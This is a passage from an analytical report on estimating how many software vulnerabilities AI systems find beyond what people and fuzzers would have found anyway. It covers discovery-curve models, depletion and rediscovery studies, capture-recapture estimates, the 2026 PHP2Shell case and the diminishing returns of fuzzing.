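*y*(*t*) = *B* ÷ (*B* × *C* × e^(−*ABt*) + 1)

- *y* is the number of vulnerabilities found by time *t*.
- *B* is the total at which the curve levels off.
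- *A* sets how quickly the finds accumulate.
- *C* sets the starting point, and equals 1/*y*(0) − 1/*B*.

The factor *y* makes discovery speed up as the software becomes popular and more people examine it, while the factor (*B* − *y*) slows discovery as fewer flaws remain. Together they produce an S-shaped curve that is steepest when people have found half of *B*. Malaiya links the three parts of the curve to the number of installed copies, which starts low, rises, and then falls as users move on.

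Early data provide very little information about *B*. While *y* is small compared with *B*, (*B* − *y*) is almost the same as *B*, so the rate is close to *A* × *B* × *y*. The finds then grow exponentially at a rate of *AB*, so a small *B* with a large *A* fits as well as a large *B* with a small *A* if the product is the same. In this invented example, both projects start with two known flaws and have an *AB* of 1 per year.

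| Years after release | Flaws found if *B* = 100 | Flaws found if *B* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 29 | 39 |
| 5 | 75 | 229 |
| 8 | 98 | 857 |

After two years, chance could easily explain the difference between 13 and 15, so an analyst who fitted the model at that point could not tell whether the final total would be 100 or 1,000.

The curve also flattens when people lose interest in the software, so waiting for it to flatten does not entirely solve the problem. One remedy is to measure effort instead of time. Course slides from Colorado State University, where Malaiya taught, use total usage as the measure, on the theory that people search popular software more. The slides replace effort with usage *u* in the earlier formula for long searches, giving *y* = *N*(1 − e^(−*λu*)), where *N* is the initial stock of flaws and *λ* is the finding rate.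 The fit for Windows 98 has *N* = 37 and *λ* = 0.000505 per million user-months, so people would have found half of the 37 flaws after about 1.4 billion user-months.

Usage is a poor measure of effort when a company can run thousands of copies of a model on an obscure library. A new search method can also raise the total, because *B* and *N* estimate what people would eventually find with the methods and interest that produced the data. If AI systems find kinds of flaws that people had been missing, the curve will start climbing again after seeming to level off.

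### Does fixing flaws reduce the stock?

Studies of depletion address the simpler question of whether people find flaws in the same old code any more slowly over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for a slowdown in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities that later became NVD. He chose programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities and dated each flaw by the release of the earliest affected version. He then counted the flaws people found in each quarter after the release of four operating systems.

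| Release | Vulnerabilities | Change in finds per quarter | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | −0.15 to +0.27 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | −0.72 to +0.10 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | −1.46 to +0.20 |

The confidence intervals, calculated here from Rescorla's standard errors, all include zero, so none of the four shows a clear decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a statistically significant slowdown in discovery on both of his trend fits.

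When he pooled all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities, the number found did fall with age. His fitted curve implies a half-life of about 2.8 years, although the paper gives 2.5 in one place and about 3.5 in another. He thought the pooled result was biased towards depletion, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old flaws. The same curve implies a total of 1,521 flaws, which would leave only 130 to find in several dozen large programs, including Windows and Internet Explorer.

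Rescorla concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and he questioned whether finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort. Failing to rule out a constant rate is weaker than showing that there was no depletion. Red Hat averaged fewer than five finds a quarter, so a fall of 0.63 every quarter would be steep, and his data are compatible with a fall twice as fast or with a slight rise.

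Ozment and Schechter thought better data might settle the question. ICAT may leave out older versions that contain a flaw, which would make the flaw look younger than it is, so they used OpenBSD's complete source history to date 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first they studied. By following only those 87, they could see whether people were running out of flaws to find in a fixed body of code, without counting flaws that newer code introduced.

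Finders reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A trend test on the gaps between reports also showed a significant decline in the reporting rate by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models from reliability engineering. In the one that passed their checks, the estimated rate fell from 0.051 reports a day, or one every 20 days, to 0.024, or one every 42 days, by the end of the period. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws, which implies that about 42 were left.

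This evidence of depletion is much better than Rescorla's evidence against it, but it comes from an unusual system. OpenBSD's developers had already audited their code extensively before the study began. Ozment and Schechter also counted closely related flaws as one and treated some bundles of fixes from other projects as single vulnerabilities, which they admit could exaggerate the decline. Like Rescorla, they had no measure of how hard people were searching, so the decline may simply reflect fading interest in code from 1998.

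Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and found that the density of known flaws fell in almost every release. Part of that fall occurred because people had less time to find flaws in newer code. A flaw in a release from 2000 had twenty years to be found, while one introduced in 2019 had about a year, so recent releases look safer than they are. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the last few releases. The density of known flaws in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend, so they concluded that developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

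*Software Security Economics* found no evidence that fix rates were falling in Mozilla's software or the Apache projects httpd and Tomcat, although in theory flaws should become harder to find. Those rates combine flaws in old and new code, so the number of flaws left in old code could have been shrinking while developers added new ones.

### How long flaws survive

The age of flaws when they are fixed helps show whether developers are catching up. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, linked 5,914 CVE records in 11 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them. They estimated when each flaw was introduced by taking a weighted average of the dates when developers had last edited the affected lines. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual errors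 had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the method works for groups of flaws but not for single ones.

| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the study | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

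The average age of flaws at the time of the fix rose by about 43 days a year. The simpler of two explanations is that developers kept adding flaws at a similar or higher rate while the code as a whole got older. The other is that developers were adding fewer flaws, so a growing share of fixes were for old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this unlikely, because it should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed roughly exponential. Encouragingly, in some projects, such as Chromium, the age of flaws grew more slowly than the age of the code, which suggests that some old parts no longer produced new finds.

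Lifetimes also give a rough estimate of the stock. If a project adds flaws at a steady rate and removes them just as fast, then:

stock = flaws added per year × average lifetime in years

A project that adds 50 flaws a year would contain about 205 at any time if they survived 4.1 years on average. It would contain about 105 with Chromium's average flaw lifetime and about 435 with Tcpdump's. These are again lower bounds, because a flaw that nobody ever finds has no recorded lifetime. For example, the curl flaw from 2001 would have been missing from any such study until 2026.

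### New code refills the stock

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the latent stock with an equation that allows for new flaws:

d*U*/d*t* = *η* − *d* − *χ*

Here *U* is the latent stock, *η* (eta) is the rate at which new flaws enter, *d* is the rate of discovery and *χ* (chi) is the rate at which flaws disappear without anyone finding them. For example, Lbath and colleagues report that one vendor used an AI model to remove a fifth of the code that was reachable before login in OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Removing that code also removed any undiscovered flaws in it.

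Faghani assumes that discovery is proportional to the stock:

*d* = *k* × *λ* × *U*

In this equation *λ* is the share of the stock that people would find per year, and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up the search. The stock stops changing when discoveries equal new flaws minus removals, or *k* × *λ* × *U* = *η* − *χ*. A higher *k* therefore lowers the stock but does not change the long-run rate at which people and AI systems together find flaws.

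In this invented example, two projects each gain 100 flaws a year, and people find 100 a year. An AI system then makes the search four times as fast.

| Years after AI joins the search | Finds per year, initial stock of 1,000 | Finds per year, initial stock of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 301 | 394 |
| 2 | 235 | 388 |
| 5 | 141 | 371 |
| 10 | 105 | 346 |

At first the rate ratio is 4 in both projects. Ten years later it is still about 3.5 in the project with the large stock but has fallen to about 1.05 in the other, although the AI system is just as good as before. An evaluator who measured the ratio only in year ten would conclude that the system added almost nothing.

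The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find, so real yields would probably drop faster at the start. It also stops counting a flaw as latent once someone finds it, even if nobody fixes it. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, so the rest were still in the code even though the model would no longer count them.

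### Are vulnerabilities sparse or plentiful?

Security researchers disagree about which column of that table is closer to reality. Lbath and colleagues describe the dispute as whether vulnerabilities are "sparse", a term they take from Schneier. If vulnerabilities are sparse, AI systems will find most of the existing ones, and the surge in reports will end. If they are plentiful, fixing them one at a time will barely reduce the number left, and developers would do better to write code with fewer flaws or limit the damage each flaw can do.

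The OpenBSD study supports the sparse view, at least for code that skilled people have audited for years. Curl seemed to fit it too in spring 2026, when Mythos found only one confirmed vulnerability after other AI tools had searched the code. But by October curl had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for a release, and Firefox was fixing about as many security bugs a week as in April. If the first sweep had removed most of what AI systems could find, that rate should have dropped, unless better models and more searching made up for it.

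Both views may be partly right, because how sparse flaws seem depends on the method used to find them. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how one researcher reported batches of flaws in the Linux kernel's USB code in 2017 and 2019. A different team then used a new technique to find more in versions others had already tested extensively. Each method might have been running out of flaws it could find, but that would have been weak evidence of how many were left for the next one.

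The most direct recent evidence comes from Lbath and colleagues, who studied high and critical vulnerabilities that were at least ten years old. Between July and October 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many of them each month as in 2025. The increase appeared in Windows, the Linux kernel, open-source packages and other software whose release dates are known. Most of it tracked the general rise in CVE records, but the share of old flaws among records with a known age also rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points. For comparison, the exponential curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted implies that about 9% of the flaws in their study had survived for ten years or more.

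Ageing code cannot explain a sixfold increase in one year, since the average age of flaws had been rising by only 43 days a year. So earlier search methods and effort must have missed a large stock of old, serious flaws. This is strong evidence against the idea that people had found nearly all the flaws in old code before AI systems arrived.

A surge of old finds is much weaker evidence about how many old flaws are left, because a first sweep would produce one whether the stock was 1,000 or 20,000. In the invented example, the two projects start at exactly the same rate. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion so far, but the number of credited finders has also grown, so total finds could keep rising even if each person found fewer.

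The data also cover little software outside the kernel, because the age of the flaw is known for most kernel records but only 2% to 3% of the others. If those shares apply to the 89,749 records published from January to October 2026, fewer than 2,700 records outside the kernel have a known age, and these may not be typical. If AI tools make it easier to trace a flaw to the change that introduced it, finders will state the age more often, and the count of known old flaws will rise even if the true number does not. This would affect the kernel figures less, because most kernel records already had a known age.

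A better test would be to repeat Ozment and Schechter's study while recording how much effort goes into the search. Researchers could pick a version of a project from before 2026, count only the flaws already present in it, and run the same AI system on it every few months with the same computing budget, fixing what it finds each time. If the vulnerabilities this system can find are sparse, the number it finds should fall sharply within a few rounds. A newer system could then search the same version. If it found many more flaws, that would show that the old system's finds had fallen because it had reached the limit of what it could detect, while other flaws remained in the code.

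## Rediscovery: would someone else have found the same bug?

When two parties search the same code without sharing results, the bugs that both find are the most direct evidence of what somebody would have found anyway. Suppose an AI system reports 100 bugs and researchers independently find 30 of them within a year. Those 30 belong in the counterfactual baseline as well as in the AI system's total. The other 70 are harder to classify, because people might have found them later or not at all.

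### Two estimates from before AI

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied flaws whose finders had kept them secret. Their data covered 207 exploits (working attacks) and the flaws behind them, from a private research group, for the years 2002 to 2016. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, uses the group as a stand-in for a government and describes the method:

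1. Choose an interval, such as a year.
2. Add the flaws that the group found during the interval to its stock.
3. At the end, count how many flaws in the stock other people had found and published.
4. Remove those, repeat for the next interval, and take the median share.

The rediscovery rate was 0.87% for 90 days, 5.7% for a year, and 40% when all 14 years were treated as a single interval. Lbath and colleagues cite the 5.7% when they discuss coordinated disclosure, which relies on nobody else finding a reported flaw before the developers fix it.

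The yearly figure may be too low. Ablon also estimates that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public, which at a constant rate would mean about 13.5% becoming public each year. Much of the gap probably comes from counting at year-end, which gave a flaw the group found in December only weeks to become public, and from using a median, which is barely affected by a few years in which many flaws became public.

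In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked instead at flaws that people had reported to developers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if the records credited two parties separately or if the developers had merged a second party's report into the first.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
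| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The sample includes only high- and critical-severity flaws, except for OpenSSL, where it also includes medium ones. Less serious flaws may be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that finders duplicated 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those at the next severity level down.

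The first version of the paper reported rediscovery rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Google's automatic fuzzing system had reported some Chrome flaws repeatedly, and those repeats were counted as duplicates. The revised paper excludes them but still counts a flaw found by both the system and an outsider. It also counts a flaw found by two people using the same tool, which matters for AI because many finders now use the same few models.

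### Why the estimates differ

The two studies' figures are not very far apart over a year, especially if the true RAND figure is nearer 13.5%, but they differ widely over three months. RAND's three-month figure is 0.87%, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

This is partly because the studies cover different flaws. RAND's came from a group that wanted to build attacks, and about 60% of them were in closed-source software. Herr and colleagues counted any sufficiently severe flaw that somebody reported, including many that a fuzzer could find. Two people are more likely to find the same flaw when it is easy to find.

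People also have more time to rediscover a secret flaw, which stays in the code, sometimes for a decade. A reported flaw normally gets a patch, after which people have little reason to report it again. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may release a patch within seven days. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but many of the flaws may have been fixed by then, so this doesn't show that interest in a flaw fades after a month.

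Both studies could have missed duplicates. The RAND study would have counted a flaw as undiscovered if a second government had also found it and kept it secret. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would be better. Herr and colleagues relied on developers' records, which can be poor. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one, so the 3.5% figure excludes the library's best-known rediscovery.

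Some of the matches may not be independent either. Researchers watch what others publish, and a run of flaws in one component attracts more people to it. This would raise the short-term rates in particular.

RAND's design suits a counterfactual baseline better because it follows flaws that nobody reported and records whether others later reported them. Its sample is less suitable, since a bulk AI scan finds many flaws that no attacker would bother to keep. As a rough estimate, others would have reported between 10 (at RAND's 5.7% rate) and 25 (at the 14.0% rate for Firefox) of the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos found in Firefox 150 within a year of their discovery. On those numbers, the great majority would have gone unreported by others for at least a year. But both rates predate AI bug-finding, and by 2026 the other searchers had capable models too.

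### Estimating the stock from the overlap

We can also estimate the latent stock from overlap, without borrowing a vulnerability density from other software. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the code contains *S* flaws. One finder reports *a* of them, another reports *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The first finder has found a share *a*/*S* of the stock. If the second finder's flaws are a random sample of the stock, about the same share of them should be on the first list:

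*m*/*b* ≈ *a*/*S*, so *S* ≈ *ab*/*m*

With *a* = 100, *b* = 20 and *m* = 4, the estimate is 100 × 20 ÷ 4 = 500 flaws. Together the two have found 100 + 20 − 4 = 116, which leaves an estimated 384 that neither has found.

The same numbers give two overlap rates that are easy to confuse. The second finder found 4% of the flaws that the first found (*m*/*a*), and the first found 20% of the flaws that the second found (*m*/*b*). If the first finder is an AI system, the 4% is the share of its discoveries that the second finder would have made anyway, and the 20% indicates how thorough it was.

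The 20% overlap rests on only four shared flaws, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 44%. The stock of flaws could therefore be anywhere from roughly 230 to 1,750.

A bigger problem is that some real flaws are easier to find than others. In this invented example, the code contains 1,000 flaws, and both finders are much more likely to find the easy ones.

| | Flaws in the code | First finder | Second finder | Expected on both lists |
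|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 55 | 11 | 6.05 |
| Hard | 900 | 45 | 9 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 6.5 |

The formula gives 100 × 20 ÷ 6.5, or about 308 flaws, less than a third of the true number. The finders often find the same easy flaws, which makes it look as if few remain. Two AI systems trained on similar data probably have similar strengths, so an estimate based on the overlap in their findings is likely to be too low.

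Finders who specialise in different types of flaw have the opposite effect. Suppose the code has 250 memory errors and 250 logic mistakes, such as missing permission checks. The first finder reports 90 memory errors and 10 logic mistakes, and the second reports 2 and 18. The expected overlap is only 1.44 flaws, so the formula gives a total of about 1,390 instead of 500. An analyst can easily correct this by applying the formula to each type of flaw separately and adding the results. Correcting for difficulty is much harder, since nobody knows in advance which flaws are hard to find.

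The formula also fails if developers fix the first finder's flaws before the second finder starts. The two lists then cannot overlap, even if there were few flaws to begin with.

### One PHP flaw, several finders

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, fixed two critical vulnerabilities known together as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a request hitting PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server.

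Several parties had come across the problem before the fix:

| Date | Who | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A member of the public | Long variables could exhaust memory and leave temporary files behind |
| 2024 | Human auditors | The same memory problem, but no proof that it was exploitable |
| 1 August 2026 | Calif, a security firm, using GPT-5.6 Sol | The first pieces of a working attack on WordPress |
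| By October 2026 | Wiz, another security firm, using AI models | Both vulnerabilities |
| 17 October 2026 | Attackers | First attempts to exploit the flaws |

Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* gives the history, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) gives the date of the first attacks.

The 2024 audit makes it hard to say whether the AI-assisted find was new. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the issue. People had therefore found the bug without AI, but it stayed in the code, and the first people to show that it was a vulnerability were using AI. Wiz's account, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), describes the exploit as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Whether the find was new depends on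 whether we count bugs or confirmed vulnerabilities.

Accounts conflict on whether Wiz found the PHP flaws independently of Calif. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, named after the programme that gave Calif its access, credits Wiz with "independently discovering and reporting both vulnerabilities". Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, cites the PHP Foundation as saying that Calif discovered the flaws and Wiz was among those who later verified them. Tzadik and colleagues refer to the bugs "we reported to PHP", which fits OpenAI's account better. Settling the question would require knowing when Wiz first found the flaws and what it had heard about them by then.

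Both firms used frontier models, so even an independent match would suggest only that somebody else with a good model would have found the flaws within weeks or months if Calif hadn't, not that people without AI were about to find them. The model was also not enough by itself. Calif says that every lab had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP, and that its own search succeeded after it asked questions based on a similar flaw that its researcher Stefan Esser had found in 2004.

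The attackers may have learned about the flaws from a leak rather than finding them independently. Wiz thanks more than ten companies for preparing defences before the release, which means many people already knew about the flaws.

One case of two people independently finding the same bug is not enough to estimate how often this happens, because a famous flaw with two finders gets more attention than the many flaws with only one. Some maintainers nevertheless act as if rediscovery were common. The Linux kernel developers immediately disclose reports that seem AI-generated, which is sensible if anyone with the same model could find the same bug within days, since secrecy would then do little to protect users. This practice also makes rediscovery harder to measure, because a second finder has no reason to report a bug that is already public.

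### What AI systems find after one another

Aisle says its system found vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, an operating system Anthropic had used to demonstrate what Mythos could do, after Mythos had searched it. It also says it received six CVE identifiers for flaws in curl that Mythos had missed, including the one from 2001. Aisle sells a competing product, so it has little reason to publicise searches in which it found nothing new. But anyone can look up the identifiers, and the finds are not in much doubt.

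These results are good evidence that Mythos missed flaws in curl. If all six flaws were in the code when Mythos scanned it, then Mythos found at most one of the seven vulnerabilities now known to have been there. The results are only weak evidence that Aisle's system is better, because Aisle's tools had searched curl before Mythos did and had presumably missed the one vulnerability that Mythos then found. Whichever system searches last will be credited with flaws that the others missed. A fair comparison would give both systems the same unpatched version and the same budget, and publish everything each one found.

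Such lists would also allow a capture-recapture estimate. The curl results do not, because the formula divides by the number of shared finds, and the two systems had none. Aisle had no reason to report Mythos's find once it had already been reported.

Davi Ottenheimer's small test on Firefox comes closer. Mythos had found 271 bugs, and two of his eight finds matched those. If all eight were real and came from the same code that Mythos searched, the estimated total is 271 × 8 ÷ 2, or about 1,080 bugs. The 95% interval is wide, from about 400 to 8,500. His models, like Mythos, came from Anthropic, so they probably tend to find the same easy bugs, which would make the estimate too low. Even the bottom of the range is well above 271, which is some evidence that Mythos had not found every bug in Firefox.

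The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger give an idea of how often one system finds the same bug again, but they are not the kind of rediscovery that matters for a baseline. Repeated finds by one model show only that the flaw is easy for that model to find. Herr and colleagues stopped counting Google's fuzzing system against itself for the same reason.

The ledger also contains a little evidence of overlap with other finders. According to Garrity, 18 of its findings already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. These make up between 0.2% and 1.1% of the entries, depending on whether one uses the ledger's size in November or in May. That is a lower limit on the overlap, because it leaves out flaws that someone else had reported but nobody had fixed, and flaws that others would have found later.

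### Additional or merely earlier

An AI find is additional if nobody else would have found the flaw, and only earlier if somebody would have found it later. Which of these applies depends on how long others are given to find it. The table shows how many of 100 flaws found by AI would still not have been found by anyone else after a given time, assuming others find a constant share of the remaining flaws each year.

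| Share others find per year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 75 | 56 |
| 26% | 74 | 22 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At RAND's rate, nobody else would have found most of the AI system's flaws even after ten years. At 90% a year, the system has mainly brought discoveries forward by a few months. Earlier discovery can still be valuable if it gets a flaw fixed before attackers find it, but it should not count as a lasting increase in the number of flaws found.

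To find out which row applies, a developer could log every duplicate report and divide by the time the flaws were open to rediscovery:

rediscovery rate = duplicates ÷ total time that flaws were reported but not yet public

Suppose an AI system reports 200 flaws, each of which stays private for an average of 60 days, and other finders report 10 of the same flaws during that time. The raw overlap is 5%. But 200 flaws for 60 days add up to 32.9 years of exposure, so the rate is 10 ÷ 32.9, or 0.30 rediscoveries per flaw per year. At that rate, others would find 26% of the flaws within a year. Reporting only the 5% would greatly overstate how many of the flaws would have gone unfound without the AI.

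A low rediscovery rate is convincing only if other people were searching the same code. If ten skilled researchers find plenty of flaws but none of the AI system's, that is much better evidence than a lack of rediscoveries in an abandoned library that nobody reads. The log should also record whether the second finder used AI. Other AI users might have found the PHP flaws within weeks, even if people working without AI would not have found them.

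A quicker test uses old flaws. Researchers could run an AI system on a release from 2020 and check which of its confirmed finds people had reported by the end of 2023, before AI systems were reporting flaws in real software. If it found 50 flaws and people had reported 15 of them by then, the other 35 would have been additional for at least three years. The model's training data may have included reports of some of the 15, which would increase the overlap and make its finds look less additional than they were.

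## Fuzzing discovery curves and the cost of the next bug

AI systems rarely search code that hasn't already been searched for bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has spent years fuzzing about a thousand open-source projects, which means running them on many generated inputs to trigger crashes and other faults. A fuzzer is an attractive baseline because engineers can measure its effort in machine-hours and it logs what it finds. But its discovery rate falls so steeply over time that a comparison with an AI system depends heavily on when the fuzzer's rate is measured.

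### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

OSS-Fuzz relies on coverage-guided fuzzers, which record the parts of a program that each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, such as a few valid image files.
2. It picks one and changes it at random, for instance by flipping some bits.
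3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which code ran.
4. If the program crashes, hangs or misuses memory, the fuzzer reports the input.
5. If nothing goes wrong but the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool.
6. It returns to step 2 until time runs out.

Step 5 gradually takes the search deeper. An input that passes an image parser's first check becomes the starting point for inputs that pass the second.

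Developers also have to write fuzz targets, which are short functions that pass the generated bytes to the code under test. Code that no target reaches stays unfuzzed however long the fuzzer runs, so a project described as "fuzzed for years" may have been only partly fuzzed.

A fuzzer finds the easy bugs quickly because many different inputs trigger them. The remaining bugs need rarer inputs, and more and more of the fuzzer's time goes to repeating behaviour it has already triggered. The cumulative curve of bugs found therefore rises steeply and then flattens.

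### The chance that the next input shows something new

Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, treats fuzzing as a problem from ecology. An ecologist collecting insects wants to know how likely the next catch is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, each input is a catch, and each distinct behaviour, such as running a certain branch of the code or triggering a certain bug, is a species. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance of a new one:

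chance that the next input shows something new ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs run so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. To see why this works, suppose each input shows one behaviour and the inputs are in random order. The last input shows something new only if no other input shows the same behaviour, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

In this invented example, a fuzzer runs 1,000 inputs a second.

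| Inputs run | Behaviours seen exactly once | Chance that the next input shows something new | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 seconds |
| 100 million | 50 | 1 in 2 million | 33 minutes |
| 10 billion | 20 | 1 in 500 million | 6 days |

Most new behaviours are harmless, so the wait for a new bug would usually be much longer.

The estimate assumes that every input comes from the same random process. That is true of a fuzzer that generates inputs blindly, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the process each time it adds an input to its pool. Suppose a file must begin with four particular bytes. Random bytes match them about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the estimate may fall almost to zero while all the code behind that check is still unexplored. Once one input passes, the fuzzer keeps it and makes variants, many of which also pass, so an estimate made just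 before then would be far too low.

### Finding the same bugs sooner, or finding new ones

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used the species model to study how extra computing power affects bug discovery. They collected data from more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing nearly 300 programs.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
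| 25 with known vulnerabilities | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 4 days (90 days for one) | 10 |

They simulated additional machines by rescaling time. If one machine found a bug after 60 minutes, they counted two machines as finding it after 30. This assumes the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead.

By this method, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the known vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding additional vulnerabilities took much more computing power. In eight-minute runs on the 25 programs, going from one machine to 32 added only about four, so each new one took somewhat more than a doubling of the machines.

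The first result follows from the method, because dividing each search time by 512 makes every search 512 times as fast. The second is a real finding about the shape of the discovery curve, and it applies equally to running one machine for longer.

The species model explains it. If an input has a chance *p*ᵢ of triggering bug *i*, the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is:

*S*(*n*) = sum over all bugs of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

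If every bug had the same *p*, the discovery curve would level off as in the simple latent stock model. Each new bug takes many more inputs than the last because some bugs are far rarer than others. For example, suppose a program's bugs have *p* values of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and so on. The formula gives 1.7 bugs after 10,000 inputs, 2.7 after 100,000 and 3.7 after a million, so each further bug requires ten times as many inputs.

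Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines stop finding bugs. If 2.5 million machines then found five more bugs, finding the next five would take 250 million machines.

Real costs are probably higher, because machines do not share discoveries perfectly. In a small trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that shared nothing did little better than 32 blind ones. However, the law applies only to a fixed method. Practitioners told Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer, such as one that uses the grammar of a file format, can make rare bugs much easier to reach.

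Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes such a case. The team won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities automatically. The team found that the hard bugs in Java programs needed structured, meaningful inputs that random changes could not produce, so it combined a fuzzer with AI agents. An AI system that raises *p* for the rarest bugs could find bugs that no affordable number of extra fuzzing machines would find.

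### What OSS-Fuzz has found

Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to figures quoted in Dangerous Errors' *Towards Identifying the Economics and Efficiency of Fuzzers vs. Agents*.

The median bug in the study was five days old when OSS-Fuzz detected it. A mature fuzzing programme therefore mostly catches recent mistakes, and its monthly total depends largely on how many bugs developers add. That total is a poor guide to what the same fuzzer would find in code that nobody had fuzzed. The five-day figure also excludes bugs that OSS-Fuzz never found, so it does not mean that fuzzing catches most new bugs within a week.

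In theory, fuzzing a project for the first time produces a burst of finds, and Böhme and Falk write that relatively little effort finds most of the vulnerabilities in an unfuzzed program. But when they started LibFuzzer from the sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz projects supplied, it often stopped reaching new behaviour almost at once, so they had to delete the samples to have anything to measure.

Ding and Le Goues plotted cumulative finds for the OSS-Fuzz projects with more than 200 bugs, and many show several bursts separated by quiet periods rather than one burst followed by a plateau. One reason is that OSS-Fuzz gives more machine time to targets that are reaching new code, which makes the bursts steeper. Another may be "fuzz blockers", bugs that crash the program so often that the fuzzer cannot get past them. About 11% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this were blockers, and fixing one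 can let the fuzzer reach new code. A baseline from a single quiet year could therefore be far too low.

CVE records would give an even lower figure. Ding and Le Goues found only 98 OSS-Fuzz bugs, or 0.4%, with a CVE record that linked to them. Many of the others were not serious, since 52% of all the bugs were of types that mainly crash a program or exhaust its resources. But nearly 3,700 were dangerous memory errors, and only about 80 of those had a linked CVE record. Some CVE records may have lacked a link to the OSS-Fuzz report, though probably not enough to close that gap. As with Firefox's bundles, comparing CVE counts would favour an AI company that requests an identifier for each bug it finds.

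### Two misleading comparisons

In an invented example, a fuzzer found 60 bugs in its first month on a project and 200 over five years, and it now finds one a month. An AI system then finds 40 bugs in its first month and four in its sixth.

| Comparison | AI system | Fuzzer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first month, fuzzer's latest month | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| AI's first month, fuzzer's lifetime total | 40 | 200 | 0.2 |
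| First month of each | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
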